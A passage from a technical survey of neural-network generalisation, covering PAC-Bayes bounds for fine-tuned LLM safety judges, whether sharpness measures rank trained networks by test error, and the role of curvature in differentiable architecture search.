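The paper's remedy is a more informative prior. One natural candidate is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt. If the prompt's negative log-probability averaged 2 nats per token, it would total 100 nats for the same prompt, and the bound would fall to 41%. The bound applies to the original model together with the chosen prompt. It accounts only for the search for the prompt and does not explain why the model can follow it.

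Another option is to train a small adaptor, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, describe earlier work that compressed language models to bound their next-token prediction loss. One method, SubLoRA, trains LoRA corrections within a random subspace, much as Lotfi and colleagues did for image classifiers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers another kind of training, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones.

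Lamb and colleagues certify judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. They freeze an existing safety model, train an adaptor on labelled examples, and then round and compress the adaptor. As in the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, the length of the compressed file determines the KL divergence, and the posterior is a single network. The guarantee therefore applies to the judge one would deploy, which is the frozen model with the compressed adaptor. It doesn't require drawing random weights or setting aside a test set.

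Their most compact adaptor has just a few trainable numbers in each layer, so the file consists mostly of instructions for reading the rounded numbers. For an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers and one two-bit number per layer, the numbers take 64 bits, and a separate 16-bit scale for each layer takes another 512. Lamb and colleagues instead use one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. Their formula converts these lengths into KL divergences of at most 410 and 63 nats. If a judge made errors on 10% of 5,000 training examples, the bound would be about 26% with separate scales and 16% with a shared one.

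They tested five safety models on four benchmarks, with bounds on the error and on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the judge's probability and the correct label. The shared scale gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations. The complexity of the adaptor affected the tightness more than the size of the underlying model did, as we would expect when the frozen weights add nothing to the bound's complexity term.

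A test-set bound would not show how the adaptor's complexity affects the guarantee, which Lamb and colleagues give as a reason to prefer their approach for understanding generalisation. Their bound shows that a very small change, selected using the training data, is unlikely to overfit. But most of a judge's ability comes from the model it started with, and the bound does not explain that ability, just as the CIFAR-10 bound did not explain what the network had learned from ImageNet.

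The guarantee also requires the frozen model to be independent of the examples used for the bound, which rules out a model already trained on the same benchmark. The prompts and responses in use must come from the same distribution as those examples. If the developers update the model under supervision, or users start sending different kinds of prompts, the old bound no longer applies and someone has to compute a new one from new data.

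## Whether sharpness ranks trained networks by their test error

Choosing among trained networks requires a ranking, which a valid bound on each one's error may not provide. Sharpness can rank image classifiers by test error fairly well, but how well depends heavily on which networks we compare and how far we perturb their weights. Sharpness measured as curvature at the trained weights often ranks networks worse than chance. Measuring it with large perturbations usually works much better, although this also fails for some architectures.

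### The batch-size finding

Much of the modern interest in sharpness goes back to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), in which Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues found that SGD with small batches reached flatter minima and generalised better than SGD with large ones. They searched a small box around the trained weights w for the highest loss, and defined sharpness as

100 × (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)).

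The finding encouraged the view that SGD generalises well because it tends to reach flat minima. However, several groups later argued that changing the learning rate can compensate for the effect of batch size, as Zhang, Reid and colleagues note.

### Ten thousand convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven training choices, with three values for each, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. Repeat runs and a second dataset, of photographed house numbers, brought the total to over 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, networks that trained faster would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone could then have predicted the generalisation gap.

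Two of the 40 or so measures combine sharpness with the norm of the weights by dividing the norm by the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%. One uses worst-case perturbations and the other uses random noise. The controlled score averages Kendall's τ over groups of networks that differ in one training choice. On this score, the worst-case measure reached 0.398 and the random-noise measure 0.360, which correspond to ordering about 70% and 68% of pairs correctly. Removing the norm did not change the scores significantly.

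The best sharpness measure was a worst-case one that scales the perturbation to the size of each weight and leaves out the norm. It scored 0.516, which means it ordered about 76% of pairs correctly. The norm of the weights alone scored 0.052, and the distance from the initial weights scored −0.341. Networks that had moved further from their initial weights therefore tended to have smaller generalisation gaps in these experiments, whereas the Gaussian PAC-Bayes bounds increase with that distance.

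The averages hide large differences between the training choices. The "rule of thumb" column below ranks the networks by the setting itself, based on the usual expectation that a smaller batch or more dropout (randomly switching off units during training), for example, gives a smaller gap.

| Choice varied | Rule of thumb | Worst-case sharpness with norm | Expected sharpness with norm | Worst-case sharpness scaled by weight size |
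|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Optimiser | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | −0.36 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Dropout reliably reduced the gap, but the worst-case measure with the norm ranked those networks in the wrong order. One likely reason is that dropout also increased the norm of the weights. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages can hide such failures. They proposed judging a measure by how robustly it predicts across different settings, including those where it does worst.

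In the batch-size row, batch size itself ranked the networks slightly better than sharpness did, so sharpness might also be no more than a noisy record of batch size. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested how much sharpness adds once we know some of the training choices. For pairs of networks, they calculated how much knowing which network is sharper reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger gap. They repeated this for every set of up to two known training choices and kept the smallest reduction.

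The best sharpness measure removed 5.4% of the uncertainty, and the two measures that include the norm removed about 2.2%. For comparison, an observer who knew every gap with a random error of about 5 percentage points would remove 5.0%, and one with an error of about 2 points would remove 16.4%. So sharpness carried a little information beyond the training choices.

### Optimisers and the probability of a function

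In 2021, Zhang, Reid and colleagues showed that changing the optimiser can break the correlation between sharpness and test error. They used two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 500 and 5,000 training images, a small fully connected network, and a 50-layer residual network. To produce a wide range of test errors, they added wrongly labelled images to the training set and trained until the network made no errors on the correctly labelled images.

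With plain SGD, flatter networks tended to have lower test error, though with a lot of scatter. Training the fully connected network with Adam or Entropy-SGD changed this relationship markedly and could break it, even though the networks generalised about as well as before. The Entropy-SGD result is notable because that method is designed to find flat minima. In the residual network, the relationship deteriorated less under Adam.

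A steadier predictor was log P(f), where P(f) is the probability that random initial weights give the same function f as the trained network. It tracked test error closely under all three optimisers. An early theorem by McAllester suggests why it might. For a prior over functions fixed before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function with no training errors satisfies

population error ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

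With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on test error is 10.6% for a function with probability e^(−50) and 20.6% for one with probability e^(−100). The formula does not include the weights, so rescaling them does not affect the bound, and changing the optimiser matters only if the new one finds a different function.

This evidence has two limitations. In the image experiments, f is the network's labels on both the training and test images, so computing P(f) requires the test images, although not their correct labels. The differences in test error also came mainly from mislabelled data. Jiang and colleagues had warned that varying the share of random labels changes the dataset artificially, and that the results may not apply to ordinary training. The experiments show that P(f) detects large differences caused by bad labels, but they provide much weaker evidence that it detects the small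 differences between networks trained on the same clean data.

### Transformers and fine-tuning

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in more modern networks, most of them transformers. Some were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Others were versions of the image-text model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, or versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

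They found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or harm generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks had lower error on data from a different distribution from the training data. Zhang, Sun and Liu report that, in the same year, Kaur and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue doesn't always predict generalisation either, even for networks trained by standard methods.

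These results weaken the case for adaptive sharpness in particular. Solving the rescaling problem did not make it a reliable predictor of test error.

### Rényi sharpness

Rényi sharpness, which measures how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions, was a response to these weak correlations. In 2025, Zhang, Sun and Liu tested it on residual networks and a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimiser. Among networks of the same architecture, Rényi sharpness had a stronger rank correlation with the gap between training and test loss than did the trace, worst-case sharpness, adaptive sharpness, several norms and a PAC-Bayes measure of flatness.

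The comparison favours measures that have a setting to tune. For Rényi sharpness, it uses the order q with the highest correlation on the same networks it ranks. For worst-case and adaptive sharpness, it uses the best of 13 radii. The trace has no setting to tune. If a measure is unrelated to the gap, τ over 30 networks has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the highest of 13 independent values would average about 0.2. Values at neighbouring settings are not independent, which makes the effect smaller. Selection alone could not produce a correlation close to 1, but it can exaggerate one measure's lead over another.

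There is some evidence that the choice of q is not arbitrary. Zhang, Sun and Liu predicted that q should be below 1 when the important eigenvalues fall into widely separated clusters, and above 1 when only a few large ones stand out. The best value of q matched this prediction in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A stronger test would use this rule to fix q before ranking a new set of networks.

They also derive two PAC-Bayes bounds that contain Rényi sharpness, but these explain little of the correlation. The Rényi entropy of n eigenvalues lies between 0 and ln n, so for a layer with a million weights, the complexity term in their second bound differs by at most 6.9 nats between the most even spectrum and the most uneven one. This is negligible with 50,000 training examples, especially since other terms in the bound can be far larger. The bounds also treat the trace as a constant, on the grounds that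 rescaling can give it any value.

### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Sharpness and complexity may both be informative, but merging them into one score may lose that information. Cheng and colleagues examined this in June 2026 by keeping the two quantities separate. They used all sixteen pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures.

The sharpness measures are the trace and largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, each computed both as curvature and with large perturbations. For the large-scale trace, they add noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half that weight's size. The complexity measures are:

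- **parameter norm**, the length of the weight vector
- **path norm**, which multiplies the weights along every path from input to output and takes the root of the sum of the squared products
- **spectral norm product**, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input
- **function norm**, the overall size of the network's scores for the classes on a fixed set of images, after subtracting the average score for each image

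Function norm depends only on the network's outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same function always have the same value.

To evaluate a pair of measures, Cheng and colleagues look for two networks of which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity. That network should have the smaller gap. If it has the larger gap, the two networks are a contradiction. The Pareto contradiction rate is the number of contradictions divided by the number of such comparisons. Here is an invented example:

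| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Gap in loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Network 1 is lower than the other three on both measures, and networks 2 and 3 are both lower than network 4, which gives five comparisons. Networks 2 and 3 are not compared with each other, because network 2 is less sharp but more complex. The only contradiction is between networks 2 and 4, where network 2 is lower on both measures but has the larger gap. The contradiction rate is 1/5, or 20%.

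Any formula that increases with both quantities, such as their sum or product, gives the same ordering in those five comparisons and makes the same mistake. Such formulas can differ only in how they order networks 2 and 3. A merged score can therefore rank networks poorly even when the contradiction rate is low, if it gets many of the comparisons that the rate leaves out wrong.

### The gain from large perturbations

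Cheng and colleagues studied twelve combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser. For each combination, they trained 48 to 60 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept only the networks that reached a training loss of 0.01 or less, which left 24 to 58 per combination.

One of the clearest improvements was for an 18-layer residual network, ResNet18, without batch normalisation. With parameter norm as the measure of complexity, the contradiction rate fell from 49.5% to 3.4% when the large-scale trace replaced the trace as the measure of sharpness. A linear formula in parameter norm and sharpness explained 21% of the variation in the gap with the trace and 68% with the large-scale trace.

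Most of this gain came from sharpness itself. The trace alone misordered 63.4% of all pairs of these networks, which is worse than guessing, while the large-scale trace misordered 19.1%. The table gives the share of pairs that each measure misordered on its own, followed by the contradiction rate for the large-scale trace and function norm together. The last column gives the share of all pairs that this rate covers.

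| Networks | Trace | Large-scale trace | Function norm | Contradiction rate of the last two | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% | 63% |
| VGG13 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% | 58% |
| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% | 67% |
| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 56.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 3.4% | 74% |
| WideResNet | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 86% |
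| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 76% |
| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 66% |
| Vision transformer, no layer normalisation | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% | 68% |

The first four rows are for CIFAR-10 and the others for CIFAR-100. The vision transformers were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, and the other networks with SGD.

We can calculate the last column from the others. Suppose two measures order shares e₁ and e₂ of all pairs wrongly, agree with each other on a share k, and have a contradiction rate of c. They are both wrong on a share ck, and exactly one is wrong on the remaining 1 − k. So e₁ + e₂ = 2ck + 1 − k, which gives

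k = (1 − e₁ − e₂) / (1 − 2c).

For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, parameter norm alone orders 36.4% of pairs wrongly. The large-scale trace and parameter norm therefore agree on only about 48% of pairs, and the contradiction rate of 3.4% covers only those pairs. A formula that increases with both quantities could order anywhere between 1.6% and 54% of all pairs wrongly. Jiang and colleagues' score of 0.398 corresponds to ordering about 30% of pairs wrongly, within groups of networks that differ in one training choice. The two studies are therefore more compatible than they appear from a comparison of 3.4% with 0.398, and the low contradiction rates do not show that merging the quantities caused the earlier weak scores.

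Large perturbations also helped when Cheng and colleagues changed the optimiser. For ResNet18 trained with AdamW, the trace had a contradiction rate with function norm of 44.1%, compared with 3.6% for the large-scale trace. With SGD, both rates were below 2%. Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that Adam breaks the correlation, but they used a measure close to curvature, so a larger perturbation might have preserved more of the correlation.

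### Function norm and pooled networks

Function norm had its clearest advantage over parameter norm when Cheng and colleagues pooled networks from different sources. These are the contradiction rates with the large-scale trace:

| Pool | Networks | With parameter norm | With function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four architectures, CIFAR-10, SGD | 152 | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| The same four, SGD and AdamW | 309 | 27.0% | 6.6% |
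| Three architectures with batch normalisation, both datasets, SGD | 88 | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| Six architectures with and without it, both datasets, SGD | 223 | 30.7% | 2.7% |

Parameter norm is hard to compare between architectures that differ in normalisation and number of weights. Function norm avoids this problem, and even on its own it correctly ordered about 84 to 90% of all pairs in these pools.

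But a pool can also make prediction easier. In the last pool, 82% of pairs contain networks from different groups. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 have 100 output scores instead of ten, which tends to raise their function norm, and the task is harder, with larger gaps. A measure can then rank many pairs correctly just by distinguishing the datasets, much as the hypothetical measure of Jiang and colleagues did with depth.

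Despite the low rate for this pool, the measures also did poorly on WideResNet without batch normalisation, where the large-scale trace and function norm together contradicted the true order in 31.3% of comparisons. The best of the sixteen pairs of measures still had a rate of 27.7%, and function norm alone ordered 29.1% of all network pairs wrongly, so adding sharpness helped very little. Comparisons within this group make up less than 5% of those in the pool but, by the formula above, account for roughly half of its contradictions.

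Cheng and colleagues do not find a single cause for the failure in these networks. Removing normalisation does not explain it on its own, because ResNet18 and VGG13 had low contradiction rates without normalisation. They leave open whether these networks need better measures of sharpness and complexity or some third quantity.

### Test loss and test error

Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss. Ranking networks by this gap can give a different order from ranking them by test error, because the loss is cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident a network is when it is wrong.

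Two classifiers for a two-class problem can fit every training image, get the same 10% of test images wrong, and differ only in the size of their scores. If the second doubles every score of the first, a winning class that led by 5 leads by 10.

| | Lead of 5 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 10% | 10% |
| Training loss | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Test loss | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Function norm per image | 3.5 | 7.1 |
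| Curvature under a relative change in the lead | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Rise in training loss if noise reverses 10% of predictions | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The function norm, the rise under large noise and the gap in loss all double, while test error does not change. The curvature falls to about a thirty-seventh of its earlier value, so it ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order for the gap in loss.

The results of Cheng and colleagues have the same pattern. Function norm and large perturbations usually ranked the networks well, while the trace did worse than chance in six of the eight groups in the table above. Large perturbations may therefore succeed partly by detecting overconfident networks instead of networks that make more mistakes. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error would test this. Overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues used the gap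 in error, held the training loss close to 0.01, and still found a useful correlation with fairly large perturbations.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that affect the ranking:

| Study | What varied | When training stopped | Perturbation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Seven choices, including depth and width | Training loss of 0.01 | Large enough for 10% training error | Gap in error |
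| Zhang, Reid and colleagues | Mislabelled data and optimiser | First epoch with no training errors | Small | Test accuracy |
| Zhang, Sun and Liu | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimiser | After 200 epochs | Curvature for Rényi sharpness | Gap in loss |
| Cheng and colleagues | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, then also architecture, optimiser and dataset | Only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01 kept | Curvature and large noise | Gap in loss |

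Curvature usually falls as a classifier becomes more confident, so after a fixed number of epochs a network can look flat because it trained quickly. Zhang, Sun and Liu tried to limit this by raising the learning rate and batch size together, so that networks would converge at similar speeds. Even in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, small remaining differences in training loss had a correlation of about 0.15 with the gap. The limit that Cheng and colleagues set is only a maximum, so networks that meet it can still have very different losses. Both classifiers in the example above would meet it, although their training losses differ by a factor of more than 100.

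The correlation between sharpness and test error can even reverse, depending on which training settings are varied. Large steps are stable only at fairly flat minima, so a higher learning rate tends to produce flatter minima whether or not it improves generalisation. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, higher learning rates usually gave smaller generalisation gaps, and sharpness ranked those networks well. In a fine-tuning task where a high learning rate damages useful pre-trained features, the flatter networks could have higher test error.

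## Sharpness in architecture search: Zela and colleagues

Sharpness can also describe a network's design instead of its weights. Neural architecture search automates design choices such as which operation each layer performs. One popular method describes the design with continuous numbers that gradient descent can adjust, so the loss has a curvature with respect to those numbers. Zela, Elsken and colleagues found in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) that searches ending where this curvature was high tended to produce networks with high test error. Others responded by searching for flat regions, but much of the link between curvature and test error seems to come from the step that converts the continuous numbers into a final network.

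### How differentiable architecture search works

Earlier searches trained many candidate networks separately, which could take thousands of GPU days. *DARTS* (differentiable architecture search; Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut this to a few GPU days by training one large network, the search model, that contains every candidate.

The search designs a cell, a small block that the final network repeats many times. A cell consists of nodes joined by edges, and each edge applies an operation to its input. The operation might be a convolution, a pooling step or a skip connection, which passes the input on unchanged. DARTS has five steps:

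1. **Mix the operations.** Each edge computes a weighted average of all its candidate operations. Operation o gets the weight exp(α_o)/Σ exp(α_o′), where the α values are the architecture parameters.
2. **Fit the weights.** Take a gradient step on the network weights w to reduce the training loss.
3. **Fit the architecture.** Take a gradient step on α to reduce the loss on a separate validation set. Ideally w would be optimal for each α, but DARTS uses the current weights or looks just one training step ahead.
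4. **Round.** After many alternations of steps 2 and 3, keep the operation with the largest α on each edge, and keep only the two strongest edges into each node.
5. **Retrain.** Discard the search weights, build a larger network from the chosen cells and train it from scratch.

Zela and colleagues studied the Hessian of the validation loss with respect to the architecture parameters, α. This Hessian does not directly measure curvature with respect to the weights, which is what sharpness usually means. It is also far smaller than the Hessian for the weights, because the full DARTS search space has only 224 architecture parameters (two kinds of cell, 14 edges per cell and eight operations per edge). Zela and colleagues could therefore compute the whole matrix, using one random batch of data.

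### What Zela and colleagues found

They built four reduced search spaces in which DARTS fails:

- **Space 1** has two operations per edge, which earlier DARTS runs had ranked highest.
- **Space 2** offers a convolution or a skip connection.
- **Space 3** adds a zero operation, which in effect removes the edge.
- **Space 4** offers a convolution or noise, which replaces the input with random numbers.

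DARTS filled its cells mostly with skip connections in the first three spaces, even though each is part of the original space and should be easier than the whole. In Space 4, it selected noise for five of the eight operations in the main cell.

During the search, the search model's validation error fell and then levelled off. Zela and colleagues rounded and retrained the current architecture every five epochs, and found that its test error eventually rose, along with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In a smaller space of 81 architectures, all of which they trained, DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it around epoch 40. In Space 1 on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue and the test error had a Pearson correlation of 0.867 across 24 architectures.

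Validation error kept improving, so they could not use it to decide when to stop the search. They used the eigenvalue instead, averaged over five epochs to reduce noise. The search stops when this average rises by more than a third over five epochs, and it returns the architecture from five epochs earlier. In Space 1 on CIFAR-10, this cut the average test error from 4.66% to 3.05%. It also lowered the average error in the other 11 combinations of search space and dataset.

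Early stopping avoided bad architectures more reliably than it found good ones. A random search that compared architectures using shared weights had a lower average test error than early-stopped DARTS in six of the 12 combinations.

Regularisation also helped. Zela and colleagues either strengthened weight decay or masked parts of the images and randomly dropped paths through the network. They did this only while fitting w during the search. The table gives the average test error on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with the average largest eigenvalue at the end of the search in brackets.

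| Maximum probability of dropping a path | Space 1 | Space 2 | Space 3 | Space 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.66% (0.85) | 4.42% (0.45) | 4.12% (0.49) | 6.95% (0.39) |
| 0.2 | 3.58% (0.21) | 4.44% (0.21) | 3.21% (0.19) | 3.98% (0.07) |
| 0.4 | 3.29% (0.18) | 3.57% (0.33) | 3.20% (0.24) | 3.77% (0.06) |
| 0.6 | 3.07% (0.27) | 3.61% (0.29) | 4.03% (0.26) | 3.53% (0.06) |

In Space 1, the strongest setting lowered the search model's validation accuracy from 87% to 79%, although the retrained architectures were better.

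RobustDARTS, the method Zela and colleagues recommend in practice, runs four searches with different amounts of regularisation, briefly retrains the four resulting architectures and keeps the one with the best validation performance. It does not compute the eigenvalue. In the original DARTS space, it reduced test error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58% to 18.01%, but made no real difference on CIFAR-10 (2.91% against 2.95%).

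### How much the correlation tells us

The table shows some exceptions. In Space 2, the mildest regularisation halved the eigenvalue without improving test error. Stronger regularisation then raised the eigenvalue but lowered the error by almost a percentage point. Eigenvalues also cannot be compared between spaces. Without regularisation, Space 4 had less than half the eigenvalue of Space 1 but a much higher error.

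For Space 1, Zela and colleagues list the individual results of the 12 runs behind the table. The correlation between eigenvalue and test error is 0.70 across all 12 runs, but −0.40 among the nine regularised ones. Of the three unregularised runs, the one with the largest eigenvalue had the lowest error. The overall correlation therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between searches with and without regularisation. Nine runs are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they provide no evidence that the eigenvalue can rank architectures found by regularised searches.

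Regularisation also changed which operations the search chose. In Space 1, the strongest setting led it to choose fewer operations without weights, which increased the average size of the final network from 2.1 to 3.2 million weights. A high eigenvalue may therefore just be a sign that the search is about to choose too many skip connections, which have no weights.

### The cost of rounding

Zela and colleagues suggest that sharp minima do badly because of the rounding in step 4, which moves the architecture away from the α that the search found. This move can raise the validation loss a lot if the minimum is sharp, but only a little if it is flat. They rounded search models without retraining them and measured the drop in validation accuracy. The drop was never large when the eigenvalue was low.

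For example, suppose an edge has two operations and the search gives the skip connection a weight of 0.6. Suppose also that the validation loss rises by ½c(p − 0.6)² when this weight changes to p, where c is the curvature. Rounding sets p to 1 and raises the loss by 0.08c, which is 0.08 for c = 1 and 0.8 for c = 10. If the search had given a weight of 0.95, rounding would raise the loss by only 0.0125 even for c = 10. The increase in loss therefore depends on how far rounding moves the weight as well as on the curvature.

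The eigenvalue is also only a local measure. An operation's weight reaches 1 only as its α grows without limit relative to the others, so a quadratic approximation around the final α cannot describe the rounded network. The drop in accuracy suggests only that the search model has become a poor guide to the rounded network. It isn't part of the reported test error, because step 5 discards the search weights.

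This is a different problem from a large generalisation gap. Zela and colleagues describe the failure as the architecture parameters overfitting the validation set. One could test that directly by measuring the search model's error on new images before rounding the model. If that error matched the validation error, overfitting could not be the cause.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) provide evidence in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* that rounding is a large part of the problem. In Space 2, skip connections had the larger α on 12 of the 14 edges. But on half of all the edges, keeping the convolution gave higher validation accuracy after the rest of the search model had readjusted. DARTS therefore made choices that were bad even on its own validation data.

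They also explain why α favours skip connections. In a DARTS search model, successive edges seem to refine the same set of features instead of computing new ones. Randomly swapping edges reduced accuracy only from 88.4% to 81.1%, whereas swapping layers in VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced it from 92.7% to 9.8%. A skip connection passes on the current estimate of the shared features, which improves as the search model trains. A single convolution gives a worse estimate, so the best mixture gives the skip connection more weight. A large α for skip connections can therefore indicate a well-trained search model, but α is a misleading guide for choosing operations.

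They instead remove each operation on an edge in turn and keep the one whose removal reduces validation accuracy most. They then fine-tune the search model for a few epochs before moving to the next edge. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10, with the early-stopping results of Zela and colleagues for comparison.

| | DARTS | Early stopping on the eigenvalue | New selection rule | New rule, α never trained |
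|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space 1 | 3.84% | 3.01% | 3.50% | 2.86% |
| Space 2 | 4.85% | 3.26% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| Space 3 | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.49% | 2.52% |
| Space 4 | 7.20% | 3.71% | 2.64% | 2.58% |

If we take the last column as what a good search can achieve, the new rule alone closes at least 90% of the gap in Spaces 2 to 4. In Space 1, where Zela and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.867, it closes only about a third, so something other than the selection rule must also matter there. The comparison is less certain for Spaces 2 and 4, because Zela and colleagues used narrower final networks there to save memory, and any difference in width would affect the results.

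The last column is also a problem for explanations based on curvature. If α stays fixed, the search never looks for a minimum in α, flat or sharp, and it still finds good architectures.

### Good architectures with large eigenvalues

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, found a counterexample to the stopping rule. They argue that the search selects skip connections partly because they make the search model easier to train. Their method adds a second skip connection to every edge, so the candidate skip connection no longer has this advantage. The added connection's weight falls from 1 to 0 by the end of the search.

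In most of their experiments, the eigenvalue grew throughout the search, yet the final architectures were good. In one search of the full DARTS space on CIFAR-10, they retrained the current architecture every ten epochs. Accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.4% during the search, and the best of the five architectures had the largest eigenvalue. Zela and colleagues' rule would have stopped this search too early.

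Chu and colleagues also compared an ordinary DARTS search with one of their own in Space 3. The largest eigenvalues were similar, at 0.52 for DARTS and 0.42 for their search, but the final accuracies were 94.84% and 97.58%. When they moved α further in two random directions, validation accuracy fell more slowly for their search. Flatness over a larger region might therefore still distinguish the two searches, as it often does for weights, but two directions and two searches are weak evidence.

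### Flatness among discrete architectures

Rounding cannot explain a link between flatness and test error if the search compares finished architectures. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested for such a link in *Neighborhood-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, using NAS-Bench-201, a public table of results for 15,625 small architectures. An architecture is flat if its neighbours, which differ from it in only a few operations, have similar validation errors.

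They took the 100 architectures with the lowest validation error on CIFAR-10 and split them into a flatter and a sharper half. The halves had almost the same validation error during the search (14.55% and 14.57%), but the flatter half had lower test error:

| Dataset | Flatter half | Sharper half |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.23% | 6.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.90% | 30.00% |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 55.17% | 56.41% |

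Ranking architectures by the average validation error of their neighbourhood, instead of their own error, raised Kendall's τ on CIFAR-10 from 0.66 to 0.76.

This is better evidence for flatness than the eigenvalue results, but it may have a simpler explanation. Validation error during a search is a noisy guide to final performance, and similar architectures tend to perform similarly. If an architecture scores well but its neighbours don't, its score is more likely to be luck. Averaging over neighbours reduces this noise, so it would improve the ranking even if flatness had no benefit of its own.

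In *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A2M)*, Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2025) search for flat regions directly. They change step 3 of DARTS to use the gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current α, which favours regions where the validation loss stays low. They added this change to seven versions of DARTS in two search spaces and report an average gain of 3.60 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

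Two of the 14 comparisons account for about 80% of that gain. On NAS-Bench-201, accuracy rose from 72.85% to 92.39% for ordinary DARTS and from 70.92% to 91.95% for PC-DARTS, a memory-saving version. Both had been failing badly. Two other methods on NAS-Bench-201 found the same architectures with and without the change. In the DARTS search space, the gains on CIFAR-10 were only 0.05 to 0.20 points, mostly within one standard deviation. Seeking flatness in α therefore seems to prevent failed searches, but there is little evidence that it improves successful ones.

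### Why this is not a PAC-Bayes result

Zela and colleagues do not derive a PAC-Bayes bound, and the correlation they report does not imply one. The search minimises the validation loss over α, so the validation set acts as the training sample for the architecture. A low validation loss at the end of the search therefore does not guarantee good generalisation, just as a low training loss does not guarantee it for ordinary weights.

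We could try to derive a bound by putting a Gaussian prior and posterior on α. With only 224 parameters, the KL divergence could be small. But the bound would also depend on how far α had moved from the prior's centre, and on all the eigenvalues instead of just the largest. It would require the weights w to be independent of the validation images, but DARTS fits w using values of α that those images have influenced. Even a valid bound would cover the search model with noise added to α, not the rounded and retrained network whose test error Zela and colleagues report.

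A bound for choosing among finished architectures is easier to obtain, and it doesn't depend on curvature or on how well neighbouring architectures perform. The DARTS space has about 10¹⁸ architectures, so a uniform prior gives a KL divergence of about 41 nats for any one of them. Suppose we train the candidates without using the validation images, and the one we choose gets 3% of 25,000 validation images wrong. With δ = 0.05, the Langford-Seeger form then bounds its error at 4.2%.

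### Ranking architectures by training speed

Ru and colleagues use training speed rather than sharpness to predict which architectures will do well. Their estimate sums the average training loss of each epoch so far, so an architecture that learns quickly gets a low score. Computing it requires no validation data or curvature measurements. They justify the estimate by the link between the marginal likelihood and PAC-Bayes bounds.

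They tested it on architectures sampled from a search model with shared weights. Each architecture inherited these weights and trained for 100 more batches. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with test accuracy after full, independent training on CIFAR-10. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. RandNAS, FairNAS and MultiPaths are three ways to train the shared weights.

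| Search space and training method | Summed training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| NAS-Bench-201, FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-201, MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DARTS, RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.11 |

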